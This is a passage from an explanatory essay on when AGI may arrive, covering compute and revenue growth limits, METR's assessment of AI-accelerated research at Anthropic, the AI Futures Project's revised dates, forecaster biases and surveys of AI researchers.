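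But growth like this can't go on for long. At eightfold a year, revenue of $100 billion in July 2026 would become $6.4 trillion in July 2028 and $51 trillion in July 2029, nearly half of the world's annual output. Even at the 2024 rate, revenue would pass $10 trillion in 2030. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and the supply of people who can do AI research doesn't quadruple every year. Todd concluded in 2025 that the world would either reach AGI by about 2030 or see progress slow significantly.

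A hypothetical forecaster thinks that each hundredfold increase in computing power has a one-in-three chance of producing AGI, if earlier increases haven't. At fourfold growth a year, the next hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years, so she assigns about ten percentage points of probability to each of those years. If growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year, the following hundredfold increase takes more than 11 years. She assigns a third of her remaining two-thirds probability to that period, or about two points a year. The probability she assigns to each year therefore falls by about four-fifths around 2030, even though her view of what computing power can do hasn't changed.

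The same reasoning applies to someone who thinks AGI is unlikely. If she gave each hundredfold increase a 3% chance of producing AGI, she would still consider the years before 2030 the most likely time for it to arrive, but would put the total chance for those years at only 3%. So the limits on inputs explain why forecasts cluster before 2030, but don't show that AGI will arrive by then.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written essays on AI and computing power, expects the slowdown to come sooner, with progress slowing appreciably from 2027. His argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) concerns reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress since 2024. At first it used a very small share of the computing power for training, so developers could scale it up without adding much to the total. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power, ten times as much of it adds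 only 9% to the total. Once it uses half, ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times larger.

Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He estimates from OpenAI's published charts that an improvement that takes 100 times as much computing power when a model thinks for longer would take about 10,000 times as much through reinforcement learning. On this view, the fast trend since 2024 was largely a one-off gain, and extrapolating it to 2028 is a mistake.

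METR's November measurements don't show a slowdown, but they don't refute Ord's forecast, which is about 2027 and after. His case would be much weaker if something other than computing power had started to drive progress, which is the third step of the argument.

### AI research done by AI

Software engineers at AI companies use AI to write code, run experiments and look for faults. If this helps them build a better model sooner, that model can do more of the work on the next one, which may arrive even sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months.

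The loop won't necessarily speed up, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster, while each improvement takes 10% more work than the last. Each step then takes 1.1/1.2, or about 92%, of the time of the one before, so progress speeds up. If each improvement takes 30% more work instead, each step takes about 108% of the time of the one before, and progress slows down even though AI is helping. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and others found that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

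A shortage of something other than programming could also hold back progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, says that faster coding does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. Suppose a team spends half its time coding and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If each project needs both in fixed proportion, even instant coding can only double the team's output. Computing power is another limit, since an AI system with many ideas for experiments still needs chips to run them.

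### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published the most influential evidence on 5 November 2026. A small team had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, where they held about 15 interviews with staff and saw internal data, including test scores for three unreleased Anthropic models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

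The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

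These figures put Anthropic close to a threshold it had set for itself. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had promised extra security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and that in August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the cuts mean readers must rely on METR's judgment for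 the central claim. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic complains that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate badly needs more concrete evidence.

The published numbers are consistent with a smaller effect. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't flatly contradict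 METR, because companies can spend more on inputs other than training compute, such as experiments, data and staff.

Employees' own estimates are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up a company. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

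OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as a full team without them, each remaining person does the work of about 1.7 people. That is a large effect, but it is far below a factor of 12, and it comes from a hypothetical trade rather than a measurement.

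### The AI Futures Project's new dates

METR's report changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence did. The group uses several milestones, which it expects to come in this order:

- *Automated coder*: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- *Superhuman AI researcher*: the company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
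- *Top-expert-dominating AI*: AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.
- *Superintelligence*: AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last three go well beyond Shane Legg's minimal AGI in research ability. None of them requires a robot that can cook.

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder was then late 2029. By the spring of 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in August the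 group shortened its timelines slightly again.

The model starts from "effective compute", which combines computing power with the quality of the methods that use it. It estimates how much an automated coder would need, when developers will have that much, and how much partial automation speeds them up before then. At first the group used METR's time horizons to set the requirement. In August the group came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the model tracks the uplift minus 1, estimates its doubling time and extends the trend to the level of an automated coder.

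In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). They think this matters much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive would, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI does not multiply in the same way. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

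They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments are worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
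| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the contributors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi. The contributors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts before 2028.

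Several of the methods depend on data or staff estimates from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate and AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration too, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3 instead of 1.7. The group's model had also given 1.7 a very low probability. The group's forecasters mostly concluded that the model was wrong and looked for the mistake in its assumptions. But a surprising measurement may also be wrong, particularly if most of the evidence for it is secret. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

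METR reported no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and has no confidence in the conclusion. It also found that Anthropic's research still advances mainly through people working with AI, but saw a few signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Automation at OpenAI is uneven, with agents succeeding on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs and serves its models.

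### Can a system that doesn't learn do the job?

People such as Demis Hassabis and Dwarkesh Patel most often name continual learning as the ability AI systems lack, and it is not obvious that a longer time horizon or a bigger training run would supply it.

METR's time horizons can overstate how well models compare with experienced employees, because METR's human testers are new to each task. METR says that people who already know a project would be faster, and Naam reports that the difference could be as much as tenfold. At that ratio, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to work that an experienced employee would finish in about four hours.

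If the difference stays at a factor of ten, longer horizons will make up for it after 3.3 more doublings, which adds 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower. But an employee keeps learning. After a year she knows which customers complain, which parts of the code are risky to change and which of her manager's requests are urgent. If her advantage over a newcomer keeps growing, no fixed number of doublings will make up for it, and the dates in the first table are too early for most jobs.

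People who expect AGI soon have two replies. First, the lack of continual learning may be easier to work around than to solve. Models can keep notes, search old messages and reread a whole project before starting, and they now complete week-long tasks without storing anything permanently. Second, AI research may be one of the jobs that needs continual learning least, because experiments produce quick results and much of the work is code. Automated researchers could then look for a solution themselves.

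The second reply makes the first AGI date depend on the feedback loop. If AI takes over most AI research in 2027, a missing ability might delay AGI by only a few months. But if research judgment itself depends on the sort of experience a person builds up over years in a laboratory, the loop can't start until human researchers invent continual learning, and nobody has a trend line for when they will.

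## How reliable are the people who give these dates?

Forecasters who use trends to predict AGI in the late 2020s still rely heavily on judgment. They have to decide which time horizon corresponds to AGI, or how long it will take someone to invent continual learning, and either decision can move their dates by years. A sceptic could therefore explain the cluster of dates before 2030 without citing the evidence, by arguing that people who expect AGI soon have more reason to say so than people who don't, and that journalists have more reason to quote them.

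### Why near dates get more attention

A company raising money for data centres or hiring researchers benefits if people think AGI is close. People who warn about AI also have a reason to emphasise early dates, because the public worries more about a danger in 2028 than one in 2060. These motives can matter even when nobody lies, since someone who expects AGI between 2028 and 2040 can mention the early end of the range more often.

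AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, describes several subtler biases in published predictions in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. People tend to publish opinions that they think others don't hold. Late dates can also go unrecorded. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the other five will describe a world without it and give no date. A reader who collects the dates will find a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is about 2050. Similarly, one database recorded Ray Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitchell Kapor about 2029 as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

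Optimists are also more likely to choose a career in AI. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, this could make experts' dates too early, possibly by decades, though the group can't rule out that experts expect AI sooner because they know more.

Forecasters also influence each other. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thanks Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Megan Kinniment for comments or discussion. All four helped produce the forecasts and measurements behind the case for AGI in the late 2020s. Agreement on a date within such a close-knit group is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Forecasters may also anchor on old dates. Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and two of the six open forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger's list are for 2029. But nobody has shown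 that later forecasters took the year from him, and people who share a good argument will also reach similar dates.

A loose definition also helps a near date survive, because the forecaster can count any impressive system released that year as a success.

### Sixty years of old predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. If a predictor mentioned only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged, so the dates don't all refer to the same kind of AI.

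The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. But about a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient because it makes the work seem important now but won't embarrass the predictor until late in her career. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI.

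The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data has a column for how each person reached the prediction, but none for expertise. Exactly 62 predictions are marked "expert authority" in that column. An AI researcher who gave an argument for his date therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Kurzweil and four others appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original finding.

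Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The cluster is still there for most groups, though the data is very sparse. The range also came from the data, and you can usually find a cluster somewhere if you choose the range after looking at the dates. *AI timeline predictions*, a LessWrong post on the same database, started from the stereotype that new technology is always 20 to 30 years away. The dates didn't fit that range very well, but they did fit 15 to 25 years.

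For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries and added some missing predictions, ending up with 65. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, but these medians come from only 13 and 16 predictions respectively. Surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements did, as you would expect if people who predict earlier dates are more likely to state them publicly. The gap varied a lot between surveys, and one survey of AGI researchers gave a date two years earlier than the public statements did.

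Today's cluster differs from the historical one because Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Daniel Kokotajlo give dates one to three years away and will probably still be working when their predictions can be checked. But 2030 was already the median of the original database in 2012, years before the first chatbots based on large language models, and it remained the median after AI Impacts changed the data. Either the old guesses were good, or 2030 was a popular answer before most of today's evidence existed.

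### The Maes-Garreau law

Another theory is that people predict exciting technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit from it. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes of MIT, who reportedly collected predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Each date reportedly fell around the year the predictor would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

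People don't tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's remaining lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how far away they thought AI was. If everyone predicted AI for the end of their own life, older people would give much nearer dates.

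This is evidence against one form of wishful thinking. The law might still hold for predictions about mind copying, which, unlike human-level AI, could directly save the predictor from death. The law also has little to do with the motives of a company trying to raise money, and it can't explain why so many dates fall before 2030, because most forecasters of any age can expect to live that long.

### Recent forecasts of AI progress

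In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

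Much of his evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. The institute itself has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an earlier survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 were closer to the actual results. The table shows forecasts from the panel and that survey, along with one from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

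| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | 40%, survey median | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60%, survey median | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62%, survey median | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32%, Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23%, Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
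| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours, most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion, superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major unsolved maths problem | About 2054, median AI researcher | Apparently September 2026 |

The last result still needs checking, which could take mathematicians several years. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

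He blames some of his errors on not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Such errors grow with time. If a forecaster assumes that time horizons double every seven months but they actually double every four, her forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 14.5 after three.

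But Todd says most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. He was also grading a group that included himself, although he reports that he underestimated the pace of progress too.

Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters may not hold for other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

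### How *AI 2027* has held up

The AI Futures Project made many checkable numerical predictions in *AI 2027* and later graded those for 2025 itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning the predicted pace and 0.5 meaning half that pace. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

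The predictions behind this average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The group also gave itself a low score for its prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up, not because it had grown slowly.

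The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions are about computing power, which the group considers less informative than the rest, so it averages by category. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical forecast from the group's original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error.

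A slower pace delays the dates less than it might seem. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and had AI taking over AI research during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, the takeover would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, or between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so its adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030. Progress then caught up somewhat, and by August 2026 the group put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd says Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

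Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. The year in the title was never the whole group's median. Todd describes the scenario as the single most likely course of events rather than a median.

Kokotajlo also described in 2021 how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judges that Kokotajlo got almost everything right. US limits on chip exports to China came about a year and a half earlier than he expected, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy two to three years earlier, and the rise in AI propaganda that he predicted didn't come. This is an impressive record, though Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and isn't a neutral judge. The record of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that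 predicted AGI by 2027, is less clearly good. In *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), a reader grades three of its major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to call.

### Musk, Amodei and the missed predictions

In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Dario Amodei said in 2025 that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code". AI Forecast Ledger lists both predictions as missed. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* also marks them wrong, but its qualifications show how hard they are to grade.

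Taylor calls Musk's prediction "mostly false" but notes that it is difficult to grade because AI's abilities are uneven. In 2025, AI beat every human in some subjects but couldn't do some simple things. Musk also said "probably", so one failure doesn't prove that his estimate was unreasonable. But in 2025 he said that superintelligence might arrive that year and added, "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." The deadline for that prediction is 31 December 2026, and a miss would be harder to excuse because he defined superintelligence as smarter than any human at anything.

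Amodei gave a percentage without saying whose code he meant or how to count it. Six months after his statement was September 2025. Taylor considers the prediction false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Counting lines only at companies whose engineers use AI for nearly everything could give a much higher figure. But those engineers might still be deciding what to build and fixing the mistakes, so AI could write 90% of the lines and do a smaller share of the work.

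Anthropic as a company has also predicted that AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners would emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". The Redwood Research post put the chance of this at about 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but said that a more precise definition and some earlier milestones would have improved it.

Most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor checked were too optimistic. This seems to conflict with Todd's findings because the two looked at different kinds of predictions. Todd mostly compared numerical forecasts, many from panels whose members all answered the same questions. Taylor collected notable public statements, and she points out that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make such statements. Cautious people in her collection had mixed results. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would solve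 more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025, but Taylor herself underestimated what language models would be able to do.

AI Forecast Ledger's score of one correct prediction out of five settled is even less representative, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions. It also has to choose how to test each one. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The site marks him wrong because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't measure how well the software reads scans. The one correct prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He bet against Paul Christiano, who now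 gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a year.

Grading predictions as right or wrong can also make the better forecaster look worse. One person in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved maths problems. He was wrong, but if September's result holds up, he was less than a year too early, while the median researcher in the December 2024 survey was 28 years too late.

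### From benchmark scores to AGI

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison was flawed, but they also made a better argument against expert dates. Experts tend to do well when they make similar judgments many times and soon learn whether they were right. AGI will arrive at most once, and nobody has had any feedback on when. Even superforecasters have proved themselves mainly on nearer events. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a 2015 study in which they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

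*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on a survey of researchers, gives two reasons to be more optimistic about forecasts. Long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. The average of many people's predictions is also usually much more accurate than one person's, though averaging helps less if they all make the same mistake.

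Forecasters who predicted benchmark scores well have shown that they can extend a trend. That skill is useful if AGI needs only more computing power and better versions of current methods, which Armstrong and Sotala call "grind". It helps much less if AGI needs a new idea, because nobody can reliably predict when someone will have one. Hassabis thinks AGI probably needs one or two big innovations, so even a perfect record of predicting FrontierMath scores would be little help in judging his date for AGI.

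A motive to give early dates makes a forecast less informative, but doesn't make it false. For example, a reader might think there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, and then hear a company leader predict it. If the leader would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming, and 60% of the time if it weren't, the reader's estimate should rise to 27%. If she would predict it 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 20% rather than fall. If the prediction came instead from an outsider who would make it 60% of the time if AGI were coming, and 20% of the time if it weren't, the estimate should rise from 20% to 43%.

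Incentives also can't easily explain why the dates move. In 2025, Hassabis moved his date several years later, although Google DeepMind had much the same reasons to promise early AGI throughout the year. The AI Futures Project also lengthened its timelines that year, even though its best-known work had 2027 in the title.

Company leaders' dates may still need a correction. If Todd's rule for their six-month predictions also held for longer ones, an event would take one to three times as long as they said. Hassabis's prediction of two to three years from October 2026 would become two to nine years, or October 2028 to October 2035. But Todd's rule comes from only 18 months of progress, and nobody has yet been able to test it on a prediction of AGI.

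## Why do surveys and forecasting panels give later dates?

Even 2035, the late end of that range, is earlier than the dates from the largest surveys of AI researchers, which range from the 2040s to almost 2100. Survey questions are often about a harder milestone than the one company leaders have in mind, and some of the answers are years old. The wording of a question can also change the answer by decades. But many researchers and forecasters do expect slower progress.

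### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, with very similar questions each time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year.

Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

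Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. This can give a later date than taking the median of the years in which each person's own curve reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 60%, a 50% and a 1% chance of arriving by 2040. The median of their 50% years is 2040, but the average chance by then is only 37%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% after 2040.

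| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts didn't publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got replies from 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. A response rate that low could skew the results if people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer. In the earlier surveys, Grace and colleagues found that most groups they compared had responded at similar rates, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. Portfolio also reports that the 2024 survey probably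 under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its sample from.

### A gap of 69 years

In every survey, researchers expect full automation of labour to become feasible at least 56 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task. These answers seem inconsistent. Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI.

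AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so nobody gave both dates. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation. Random groups of that size should hold similar views on average, so the gap must come from the difference between the questions.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the 69-year gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation. One difference is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so someone who fears a world war would give a later date for full automation. But this could explain the whole gap only if many respondents expected a disruption that holds science back for generations.

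In a 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two ways respondents may have misread the questions. They may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may ignore the instruction about feasibility and estimate when employers will actually adopt the machines. The first explanation is doubtful, because the same respondents had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Their most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, healthcare, management and the arts. Apart from healthcare, these are mostly desk jobs. Adoption delays could explain part of the 69-year gap, but factories took far less time than that to benefit from electrification.

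The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be especially hard to automate. The HLMI group didn't have to think of a hardest case, so they may have read "every task" and pictured only most tasks. AI Impacts could test this by asking people to name the hardest task they can imagine before they give a date for HLMI.

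The question format also affects the forecast. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years. It gave the other half three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. In 2023, the people who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, although a person with a fixed opinion would give consistent answers in both formats. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a similar split a year earlier, 29 years against 46. Perhaps seeing a date 50 years ahead makes slow progress seem normal. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

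The format also makes the 2116 date for full automation less reliable than it looks. For respondents who got the fixed dates, the furthest was 50 years ahead, or 2073 in the 2023 survey, so the survey's results for 2116 are mostly extrapolated from the fitted curve.

In a third approach, AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection for human-level AI was 19 years, compared with 24 and 93 years from the other two approaches. Researchers probably don't have a settled date in mind, and work one out from whatever the question makes them think of.

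The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds the late answers hard to take seriously. He asks whether researchers really expect AI to do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two human generations before it can do every other job. Random assignment doesn't explain this gap, because the same people gave dates for full automation and for automating AI researchers. Their answers make more sense if they doubt that automated research would speed up progress much. In 2023, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within 30 years.

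### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a fixed group of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters who make new predictions every month. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they predicted when AGI would arrive, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

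LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better tools. Running the system also can't cost more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If an hour of an architect's work costs $80, a system that needs $500 of computing to replace it doesn't count.

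The panel gave the probability that more than half of its members will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, so it was predicting opinion as well as technology. Someone would have to compare the system with the best translators, actuaries, lawyers and other professionals, and a panel might argue for years about whether the evidence was good enough.

The median expert gave it an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 if it happens.

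The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their unconditional median around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people, but saying that LEAP's experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050 overstates their forecast.

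### Metaculus and the model car

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has run two questions on AGI since 2020. One is about when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced, and the other, harder question drops the word "weakly". Both require a "single unified software system" (Metaculus, 2023), so a company can't use a different program for each test. A copy of the harder question on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, describes a two-hour conversation in which human judges can send text, images and audio files and try to identify the machine.

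| Question | Test | Do current systems appear to meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a typed Turing test at the level of the Loebner contest's silver prize | Probably, if told to imitate a person |
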